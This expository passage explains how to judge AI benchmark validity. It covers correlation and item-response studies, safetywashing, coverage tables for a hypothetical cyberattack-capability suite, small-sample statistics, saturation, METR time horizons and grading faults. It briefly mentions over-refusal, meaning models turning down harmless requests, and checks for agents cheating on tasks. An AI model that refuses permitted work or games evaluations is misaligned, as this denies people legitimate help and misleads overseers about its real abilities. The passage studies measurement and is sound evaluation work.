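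Many designers also chose items because they were easy to get, which is called *convenience sampling*. In their results, Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% of the papers relied on it entirely and 27.0% partly, a total of 39.3%, but elsewhere they give 27.0% as if it were the total. This kind of sampling can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, AIME, an American maths competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses them would not show how well a model calculates with large numbers.

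The 53.4% figure for validity evidence includes some weak evidence. Bean and colleagues counted papers that used real-world tasks, but also papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. About a third of the papers compared their benchmark with similar ones, which is the first step towards convergent evidence.

GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren, is a fairly good benchmark in this respect. The paper that introduced it explains what the problems involve, uses newly written problems instead of existing ones, and reports results over several runs. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They are less comfortable with treating the scores as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and nobody has separated the three.

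The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, and it provides little evidence about the private suites used in release decisions.

Its bigger limitation is that it examined papers, not scores. A test's quality can differ from how well its designer defends it. Finding out which tests agree with each other requires running many models on many benchmarks.

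### Reading a small correlation matrix

Such a study usually starts with a *rank correlation*, which describes how similarly two tests order the same models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on one test and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on another. With *n* models and a difference *d* between each model's two ranks, Spearman's formula gives

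ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

Now suppose that the hypothetical developer runs a larger group of models on two tests of reasoning and two of refusal. One test in each pair is multiple choice. The other asks for free text, which a second language model marks. The invented correlations are:

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, free text | Refusal, multiple choice | Refusal, free text |
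|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Reasoning, free text | 0.60 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Refusal, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Refusal, free text | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 |

The two reasoning tests agree fairly well (0.60) and the two refusal tests agree poorly (0.30), so tests with the same name average 0.45. Tests with different names but the same format average 0.60 (from 0.70 and 0.50), so in this group format affects how models rank more than ability does.

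The multiple-choice refusal test looks especially doubtful as a measure of refusal. It correlates at 0.50 on average with the two reasoning tests, but at only 0.30 with the other refusal test. The developer should hesitate before using it as evidence that a model refuses harmful requests.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Real benchmarks don't come in such neat pairs, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 models on 17 benchmarks of capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 of safety, such as refusal, bias and privacy, using up to 1,000 items from each. The models ranged from very small open models to commercial systems such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

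The descriptions in benchmark papers vary so much that Desai and colleagues had to devise their own groups. For example, they put a benchmark described as a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and one described as a "content safety dataset" under "safety detection". A poor grouping could produce weak correlations even if every benchmark in the group were sound.

They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best models scored barely higher than the middling ones. On the other four, models ranked differently than in published results, apparently because they had given answers in a form the grader could not match. They calculated the rank correlation for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, then compared the average correlation within groups to the average between groups.

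Capability benchmarks in the same group ranked models similarly. The rankings from safety benchmarks were much less consistent. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower, and many pairs of tests for refusal, safety detection or bias had correlations near or below zero.

The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Excluding summarization, which differed from the rest, a reasoning benchmark agreed with benchmarks of other capabilities about as well as with other reasoning benchmarks, and the average difference in agreement was zero to two decimal places. Such tests provide convergent evidence but almost no discriminant evidence, so their rankings give little reason to think that "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities.

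### One ability or two?

Two benchmarks can produce similar rankings even if models succeed on them for different reasons. Desai and colleagues therefore also looked at the answers to individual items, using *item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing. The simplest version, the one-parameter logistic or 1PL model, gives the probability that model *m* answers item *i* correctly as

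P(*Y*ₘᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θₘ − *b*ᵢ))).

Here θₘ is the model's ability and *b*ᵢ is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below.

The researchers fitted this formula in two ways to every pair of benchmarks that mark each answer as right or wrong. The one-trait version gives each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, while the two-trait version gives it a separate ability for each. If the same models are strong on both benchmarks, the second version will predict their answers little better than the first. If some models are strong on one and weak on the other, the first version will predict their answers badly, because a single ability has to fall between their two levels.

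The researchers hid 20% of the results, fitted both versions to the rest and tested how well each predicted the hidden ones. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a version assigns a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. They repeated this with ten random splits. The average gain from using two abilities was:

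| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Two of knowledge | 0.002 |
| Two of reasoning | 0.016 |
| One of reasoning, one of knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two with the same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Two of refusal | 0.021 |
| One of refusal, one of over-refusal | 0.062 |

Assuming separate abilities improved predictions slightly more for two reasoning benchmarks than for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Like the rankings, this suggests that a reasoning test is no closer to another reasoning test than to a knowledge test.

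The largest gain was for refusal and *over-refusal*, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. Designers created over-refusal tests to catch a failing that refusal tests miss. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42, so the two kinds of test do measure different things.

All of these gains are small, and the uncertainty ranges Desai and colleagues report reflect the choice of items but not of models. The 1PL formula also assumes that each benchmark measures one thing and that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Desai and colleagues say these assumptions probably fail for some benchmarks, and they treat a poor result as a reason to look more closely.

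### When the format matters more than the name

Some of the agreement between benchmarks came from their design. Desai and colleagues asked whether two different benchmarks of gender bias agreed more than the gender and race sections of a single benchmark. The sections agreed far more, by 0.72 on average. The problem is the low agreement between different tests of gender bias. Agreement within a benchmark is not surprising, because a model that is biased about gender may well be biased about race too.

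The researchers tested how well a shared concept (reasoning, comprehension or refusal) and a shared format predict the correlation between two benchmarks. With three formats (multiple choice, free text that a program matches to an answer, and free text that a language model judges), format had a weight of 0.275 and concept 0.138. When they reduced the formats to two, judged by a language model or not, the weight for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer improved the prediction.

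This second result is hard to interpret because every benchmark that needed a language model as judge was a test of safety. The analysis therefore can't fully separate the effect of the judge from whatever free-text tests of refusal have in common. One multiple-choice test of refusal gives cleaner evidence. It ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like free-text tests of refusal, much as in the invented matrix.

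### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

BBQ is a widely used benchmark of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The passage doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be poor at detecting that information is missing.

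An earlier analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues had linked BBQ to reasoning, so Desai and colleagues had a specific hypothesis to test. They took BBQ's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring the sign, and subtracted its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. The correlation with reasoning was stronger by 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

A second bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, was closer to the knowledge benchmarks than to the bias benchmarks. Models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender, and score worse if their predictions differ between demographic groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may therefore get a worse score. As a check, the researchers ran the same test on OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, which clearly remained with its own group of benchmarks.

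The result for BBQ applies to its accuracy score, which developers report more often than its separate bias score. Desai and colleagues checked which of the benchmarks in their study developers had reported for 11 recent models, and BBQ accuracy appeared for three. It was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A rise in BBQ accuracy from one model to the next may reflect better reasoning with no change in bias.

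The comparison favors reasoning, because bias benchmarks agree poorly with each other and nearly any test that tracks general ability would look closer to reasoning than to bias. The gym question makes the result more convincing, because it shows how a model could fail through bad reasoning.

When the researchers split the models into those from before October 2024 and those from later, eight of the study's nine main results held in both halves. The ninth, the check on OR-Bench, was in the same direction but became too uncertain with half as many models. All nine held when a different language model judged four of the benchmarks.

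### Safety scores that track general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) reported that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score, which suggests that these benchmarks may partly measure capability. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

Desai and colleagues found a similar but modest pattern for benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, which correlated with capability benchmarks only 0.04 more strongly than with tests of other safety concepts. On the privacy and unsafe behaviour tests, more capable models tended to do worse. A developer therefore could not present a gain in capability as progress on those tests, although the tests might still be measuring capability in reverse.

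### What the correlations leave open

Many of the high correlations may reflect a single general ability. The models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, so they differed widely in general ability, and almost any two capability tests would rank them in a similar order. In the same way, height correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, even though they are different things.

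A small calculation shows how this could hide a real difference. Suppose two reasoning tests correlate at 0.70 with each other, and each correlates at 0.80 with general ability. A knowledge test also correlates at 0.80 with general ability and at 0.64 with each reasoning test. The figures 0.70 and 0.64 look almost the same. The standard formula for removing a third factor *g* from the correlation between *x* and *y* is

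(*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ*g* × *r*ᵧ*g*) / √((1 − *r*ₓ*g*²)(1 − *r*ᵧ*g*²)).

This gives (0.70 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.17, for the two reasoning tests, and zero for a reasoning test and the knowledge test. The reasoning tests do share something, though the raw correlations barely show it. Desai and colleagues did not make this correction but suggest it as future work. Until someone does, their data show that capability benchmarks add little to each other in ranking models of very different strength, but not that reasoning and knowledge are one ability.

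Some constructs are also composites by design. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, adds up marks for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. The total can be useful even if the five signs don't correlate with each other. Dropping a sign because it correlates weakly with the others would be a mistake, because the score would then miss problems that show up in that sign.

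The hypothetical developer's suite is partly like this because its four groups of tasks cover different jobs, and a model may do one well and another very badly. Weak correlations between the groups would be acceptable, and a good reason to report the four results separately, as Bean and colleagues recommend for any ability with several parts.

Two tests can both be sound and still disagree because they define the same word differently. One test of refusal might use requests for weapon designs, and another might use requests for a private person's address. A model could refuse most of the first kind but comply with many of the second. For this reason, Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement between safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are bad. Whether or not the benchmarks are bad, a decision-maker who hears that a model scored well on refusal also needs to know which requests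 it refused.

Correlations are therefore more useful for raising doubts about a benchmark than for resolving them. Desai and colleagues have released their data, so a designer can run a new benchmark on some of the same models and see which existing tests it resembles. The designer would still need to read the items, as the gym question shows.

### Are benchmarks mainly for ranking?

Benchmarks have succeeded even though it is hard to show what they measure. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt offers an explanation that does not depend on construct validity. Hardt accepts many of the usual complaints, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and often fail to carry over to the real world. But Hardt finds that they have worked, because their main scientific product is a ranking of models rather than an evaluation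 of any one model.

The main example is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Hardt notes that it supported steady improvements in models for nearly a decade, despite intense competition. He and Olawale Salaudeen built ImageNot, a dataset of similar size but very different content. When they trained the best-known ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, even though their accuracy differed.

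Benchmark rankings have had large effects on the field. In a 2026 Quanta Magazine interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, John Pavlus recalls a 1987 speech benchmark on which the most advanced AI could not beat simpler statistical methods. The result contributed to a long decline in funding. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin and set off the current boom. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* calls beating the best previous score the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase it takes from Hardt. But Hardt also calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken, though fixable.

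The ImageNet evidence does not apply directly to language models. ImageNot compares designs trained on the same data, whereas companies train language models on different and mostly secret data, which may resemble one benchmark more than another. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that model rankings are still fairly dependable for capabilities, since most capability benchmarks rank models alike. Rankings are much less dependable for safety, where they change with the benchmark. Even a dependable capability ranking may show only which model is stronger in general.

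Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* sorts the decisions a benchmark can serve. A benchmark can get three things right: the order of the models, the level of their scores, and the construct, which is the ability it is meant to measure. Someone who uses it as a compass, to find out which direction is better, needs the order, while someone who uses it as a certificate needs the level as well. In 1967 the evaluation theorist Michael Scriven drew a similar line between *formative* evaluation, which helps people improve something they are still developing, and *summative* evaluation, which judges the finished product.

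A ranking of models is enough for deciding which of two training methods to pursue, or which of several models to try first for a job that resembles the benchmark. It can't show whether the best model is good enough, how much better it is than the next one, or whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Regulators face the threshold problem too, since the EU's AI Act, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out, names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

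Suppose a weak scaffold makes every model solve five fewer of the hypothetical developer's 120 tasks. The ranking stays the same, but a model that would have solved 24 tasks solves only 19, so the developer releases it without safeguards.

A ranking is enough to clear a new model on the grounds that it is weaker than an older one, but the ranking has to be on the dangerous ability. Suppose the older model solved 18 tasks and the new one solves 16. The new model seems weaker, but if 12 of its 16 successes were in writing exploits, where the older model had 6, it would have solved twice as many tasks in what may be the most dangerous part of an attack.

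## Does the suite cover enough of what matters?

The newer model succeeded at twice as many exploit-writing tasks as its predecessor but still ranked below it, because those tasks made up only a quarter of the 120 in the suite. If they had made up half, and each model had kept the same success rate on each type of task, the newer model would have ranked higher.

Every suite is a sample from a much larger space of tasks. The hypothetical developer uses its 120 tasks to estimate what the model could do with the thousands that attackers might give it, much as a pollster interviews 1,000 voters to learn about millions. Good coverage requires enough tasks from each part of the space that matters to the decision.

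### Drawing up a coverage table

One way to check coverage is to put the scenarios from the threat model in the rows of a table and the abilities they call for in the columns. The designers then split the columns by difficulty, add any important conditions, such as internet access, and count the tasks in each cell. The hypothetical developer's table might look like this:

| Scenario | Finding flaws | Writing exploits | Moving through a network | Avoiding detection | With internet access |
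|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal attacks a small firm | 15 easy, 3 hard | 14 easy, 2 hard | 16 easy, 4 hard | 18 easy, 6 hard | 12 of 78 |
| Insider attacks a power company | Not needed | 2 easy, 0 hard | 10 easy, 0 hard | 6 easy, 0 hard | 0 of 18 |
| Expert attacks widely used software | 4 easy, 8 hard | 5 easy, 7 hard | Not needed | Not needed | 0 of 24 |

"Not needed" records a judgement that the attacker already has the ability or can do without it. A zero marks a gap in the suite's coverage. The suite has no hard tasks for the insider scenario, so the developer can't conclude whether the model would get an insider through a well-defended network. Its estimate for that cell should stay roughly where it was before the test.

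Results from a neighbouring cell sometimes help fill a gap. If the model had failed all ten easy network tasks in the insider row, it would probably fail harder ones too. But that inference doesn't hold if both of its network successes came from those ten tasks. The small-firm row is a poor substitute because a power company has different equipment and defences.

Comparing a table's column headings with an outside list is an easy way to find categories that nobody thought to include. Irregular's list of cybersecurity evaluation types includes social engineering, which tests whether a model can get people to do something, for example with a phishing email. The developer's suite has no such tasks, and its table doesn't show the gap because it has no column for them.

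### How to choose the tasks

In *random sampling*, every task in the space has a known chance of selection. This lets the developer calculate a margin of error, but it requires a nearly complete list to draw from, such as a catalogue of known software flaws. It can also miss rare but important tasks. If one flaw in ten is severe, a random set of 30 will contain three severe flaws on average, but about 4% of such sets will contain none.

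*Stratified sampling* avoids this by dividing the space into groups and drawing tasks from each. Suppose the designers choose 15 routine flaws and 15 severe ones, and a model finds 9 of the routine flaws and 3 of the severe ones, or 40% of the set. If 90% of real flaws are routine, its expected success rate on real flaws is 56% (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%). The developer needs to reweight the results this way before making a claim about flaws in general.

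In *targeted sampling*, designers pick tasks because success on them would be especially worrying. This is an efficient way to show that a danger exists, but the share of these tasks that a model solves does not estimate its success rate on a broader set of tasks. Designers can also choose the next tasks based on the model's results so far. Gekker and colleagues say this can yield more information but may make the suite inconsistent.

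*Convenience sampling*, or using whatever tasks are easy to get, was widespread in the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed. The commentator Ramez Naam describes a common form of it in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that testers need tasks a program can mark as a success or failure, which biases benchmarks towards clear-cut work and away from messy work. A margin of error doesn't account for this bias, because more tasks of the same kind would have it too.

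### What 30 failures can rule out

The hypothetical model solved none of the 30 tasks on avoiding detection, but its true success rate on such tasks may not be zero. If the rate were *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. This chance is 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

By the *rule of three*, a statistical shortcut, the true success rate after *n* failures and no successes could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 30 tasks this is 10%. At any higher rate, 30 straight failures would happen less than one time in 20.

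A rate of 10% could be dangerous, because an attacker who tried ten separate targets would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. The developer would need about 300 tasks without a single success to bring the limit down to 1%.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The designers drew the tasks at random from the space the claim is about.
- The tasks are independent of each other, and not versions of the same few problems.
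- Each task was solvable, the grader was right, and the model was doing its best.

If the 30 tasks were six versions each of five problems, and the model did equally well on all versions of a problem, the developer would have only five independent results. The limit would be about 45%. The shortcut gives 60% because it is inaccurate for small samples. If the designers had chosen the tasks for convenience, the calculation would apply only to similarly convenient tasks.

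The uncertainty is similar when a model succeeds only a few times. The model succeeded on 2 of 30 network tasks, one short of the 3 that would meet the 10% threshold for insiders, but under the same assumptions its true success rate could be almost 20%.

### Variation, difficulty and overlap

Irregular wants a suite to vary along any feature that could affect how future systems perform. Seemingly trivial features, such as the type of service under attack, the style of the code and added irrelevant information, can noticeably change a model's success rate. Gekker and colleagues give the example of cryptography code whose variable names refer to unrelated standards, which may mislead a model. A suite with only one style of code could miss a sudden improvement on other styles.

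Designers should also choose task difficulty deliberately. Irregular usually prefers a range, with some tasks easier than the capability threshold, so that the decision-maker can see a model approaching it. Tasks of similar difficulty can also be useful, for instance when the only question is whether a model has passed a particular level.

Irregular's third demand is overlap, meaning several tasks that test the same skill. Every task has hidden assumptions about how a model will approach it, so a capable model may fail one task for an odd reason and a weak model may pass by luck. Results on the other tasks help to reveal such cases. Overlap conflicts to some extent with the need for independent tasks. Ten tasks that test one skill in different programs are useful, but ten copies of one program with the names changed are closer to a single task.

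The suite's overall score should also make sense to its users, who may not be experts in the field. Irregular considers this even more important than how each evaluation is scored, and says it usually takes several scores rather than a single pass or fail.

### Four scores or one?

The decision-maker's single figure of 15% hides a score of 33% on finding flaws, well above the 20% cutoff for the whole suite. Different ways of combining the four group scores give very different results:

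| Method | Result | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 15% | The tasks match the mix in real use, and success on one kind makes up for failure on another |
| Maximum | 33% | One ability is enough to enable the harm |
| Minimum | 0% | The harm requires every ability |
| Weighted sum (50%, 20%, 20%, 10%) | 22% | The abilities differ in importance, and the decision-maker can defend the weights |
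| Profile | 33%, 20%, 7%, 0% | Experts will interpret the results |

An average would suit a business choosing a customer-support agent if the suite contains refunds and cancellations in the same proportions as the business's real traffic. For the developer, an average is a poor choice if the likely attacker is an expert who only needs help finding flaws, and the maximum is more appropriate. If the developer is instead worried about a model carrying out an entire attack alone, the weakest ability matters most, and the score of zero is more reassuring, subject to the 10% limit.

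With a 20% cutoff, a developer using the average would release the model without safeguards, but one using the maximum or the weighted sum would add them. The developer therefore needs to choose both the cutoff and the scoring method before the test.

Using the highest group score also causes more false alarms. Suppose a model's true success rate is 10% in all four groups. By luck, it has about a 26% chance of reaching 20% in at least one group, but well under a 1% chance of reaching 20% on the whole suite. A developer that uses the highest score should either accept more false alarms or put more tasks in each group.

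A profile leaves these choices to the reader. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published an assessment of how often its agents completed the company's own research work without human help. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents completed 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours. But they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing software to run and serve finished models. A manager who knew only the 46% figure would trust the agents too little with the monitoring and too much with the software. Long profiles are hard to read, so the developer might report its four groups and keep the full coverage table for the experts.

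### Floors, ceilings and saturation

A test has a *floor* if the systems fail nearly everything and a *ceiling* if they solve nearly everything. In both cases, the results show little about how the systems differ. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that a model's 98% success rate on the 82 shortest tasks in a suite adds almost no information. The 1PL formula from item response theory supports this. It gives the information a task provides about a model's ability as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 at a 50% chance and about 0.02 at 98%, so the 82 tasks together would provide about as much information as six tasks that the model had a 50% chance of solving.

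In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as *saturated* when the top models' scores are both too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest level that seems achievable. If the scores are close together but lower, the benchmark has only *stagnated*, and the scores of better models may spread out again.

To measure how close the scores are, the researchers take the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ on a benchmark with *n* items, and calculate

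SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*)

index = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²).

The standard error (SE) estimates how much the gap could vary by chance. A saturation index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the standard error. For a benchmark of 400 items with scores of 92% and 88%, the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points and the index is 0.84, which counts as high saturation.

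Akhtar and colleagues applied this to 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly ones that appeared in developers' reports or in widely cited papers. They found high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7) in 29 of them. The share was 43% for benchmarks less than two years old and 55% for those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

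The figure of 29 depends heavily on how sampling error is calculated. The usual formula divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n* so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. With the usual formula, the benchmark of 400 items would have an index of 0.03, which counts as low, instead of 0.84. When the researchers made this change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks barely changed. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

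The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the top models are all stuck at 30% can get a high index. Some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated rather than saturated. The finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated also results partly from the formula, because it includes *n*.

Designers often keep test items private to make a benchmark last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference between public and private benchmarks and advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a benefit.

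Saturation is good news if the benchmark is valid and the models have mastered the task. A saturated test can still support a decision whose threshold is within its range. If every new model solved all 30 of the developer's tasks on finding flaws, the group could no longer rank them, but the developer would know that each model needed safeguards. The test would be useless for a higher threshold, such as finding flaws that no human expert has found. Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark, and Irregular advises designers to estimate a suite's shelf life.

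### Where METR ran out of long tasks

METR's *time horizon* is a prominent measure that reached its ceiling. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then fits a curve relating an AI agent's chance of success to this human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

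The estimate depends heavily on tasks near the point where the agent starts to fail. In 2025 the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, and according to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, METR had only 14 tasks of that length. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which gave tighter estimates for recent models (METR, 2026). Only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. In May METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

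Five tasks give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate on similar tasks. Under the same assumptions as before, a model that solved all five could have a true success rate as low as 55%, and a model that failed all five could have one as high as 45%. METR runs each task six times, which improves the estimate for those five tasks but doesn't add new ones.

The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) says this probably makes the 50% horizons of the most capable models too long. One approach suggests a correction would shorten them by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

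METR also can't accurately measure a 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. That would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the rule of three, showing that an agent fails less than 1% of the time at a given length takes about 300 tasks without a failure. Anyone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised may care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% horizon.

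Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty even below 16 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A coverage table that sorts tasks by human time could have several columns of tasks that are equally hard for the model.

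METR's suite also covers a narrow range of tasks, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually, partly because models perceive images poorly. *Against the METR graph*, by the critic Nathan Witkin, quotes METR's own list of conditions that its tasks mostly leave out, including dealing with other agents, making do with scarce resources and working where mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. These omissions are good reasons not to apply the horizon to jobs in general, but they don't show that it is inaccurate for self-contained software tasks.

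METR has since widened its coverage. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, presents new evaluations of abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, says the update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some other capabilities continued to improve exponentially, so a suite with only automatically marked tasks would have made the same models look better.

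Adding tasks makes old and new results harder to compare. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) looked at seven systems that METR had measured with both the 170-task and the 228-task suites. When the horizon doubled on the old suite, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Seven systems are too few for a precise figure, but a developer that replaces its tasks should at least run some older models on the new tasks before it keeps the same cutoff.

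### Breadth, depth and cost

The number of tasks needed for full coverage grows quickly. The hypothetical developer's table has nine combinations of scenario and ability that matter. Testing each at two levels of difficulty, with and without internet access, makes 36 cells. The 120 tasks would come to about three per cell. To rule out a success rate above 10% in every cell, the developer would need about 30 tasks in each, or 1,080 in total.

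Running the tasks also takes time. METR does about 1,000 runs per model, which could in theory finish in a day, but technical failures, task repairs and checks for cheating stretch the process to at least one or two weeks.

Gekker and colleagues describe a trade-off between the number of tasks and their quality. One excellent task rarely supports a conclusion, and many poor ones usually don't either. Designers must also choose between testing one critical ability thoroughly and testing several lightly. Gekker and colleagues say both choices should depend on the decision the suite is meant to inform, and they give no formula for making them.

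The hypothetical developer would therefore focus on the cells whose results could change its action. The model has already solved a third of the tasks on finding flaws, so if that is enough to require safeguards, more of them would add little. If insiders are the main worry, the developer could write 30 hard network tasks for the power-company scenario. If the model failed all of them, the developer could rule out a success rate above about 10% there. Spreading the 30 tasks over all 36 cells would give fewer than one task per cell.

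## Are the tasks and the grading correct?

The 30 hard network tasks would fill the gap in the hypothetical developer's suite only if the tasks and their grading were correct. If a model broke into the power company's network but the grader marked the attempt as a failure, the developer would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do it.

Four kinds of fault can make a result wrong:

- The answer key is wrong, so a model loses a point for the right answer and gains one for repeating the key's mistake.
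- The task is ambiguous or impossible, often because the instructions leave out something the solver needs.
- The grader rejects correct work, although the task is clear and the key is right.
- The grader accepts incorrect work.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an ambiguous task from the benchmark CritPt. The task is to find the energy of a quantum system, but it doesn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. In another benchmark, PHYBench, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The reference answer was (√6/18)P, which is the same quantity, but the grader gave the model no credit.

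### What faulty tasks do to a score

Suppose that 12 of the hypothetical developer's 120 tasks reject every correct solution. No model can then score above 90%, and the model's 18 successes are 16.7% of the 108 sound tasks. If instead all the tasks are sound but 4 of the 18 successes are false passes, the score falls to 11.7%. With both faults, the score on the sound tasks is 14 out of 108, or 13%.

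All of these scores are below the 20% cutoff. But leaving out the 12 tasks assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest. If its solutions to 6 of them were correct, it solved 24 tasks and needs the safeguards. The testers therefore have to read the rejected attempts as well as count the broken tasks.

The same 12 broken tasks matter more as models improve:

| Tasks passed | Score | Failures | Share of failures caused by broken tasks |
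|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15% | 102 | 12% |
| 60 | 50% | 60 | 20% |
| 96 | 80% | 24 | 50% |
| 105 | 87.5% | 15 | 80% |

The last column is *e*/(1 − *s*), where *e* is the share of broken tasks and *s* is the score. A model that passes 105 tasks seems to fail a little over a third less often than one that passes 96. On the sound tasks, it fails 3 times and the other model fails 12 times, so it fails three quarters less often.

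False passes distort low scores the most. If a grader accepts 3% of wrong attempts, a model that can't do any of the 120 tasks will pass three or four of them, while a model that can do 100 will gain less than one extra pass. Low capability thresholds are therefore especially sensitive to lenient graders. If the threshold is 3 successes in 30 network tasks, one false pass can decide whether a model reaches it.

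### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contains a checklist for finding such faults in tests where a model takes many steps, for example to operate a website or repair a program.

The checklist separates two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Impossible tasks and tasks with shortcuts fail this condition. *Outcome validity* means that the grader's verdict correctly shows whether the agent succeeded. Wrong answer keys and graders that are too strict or too lenient violate it. The checklist also covers reporting, including whether designers disclose known faults.

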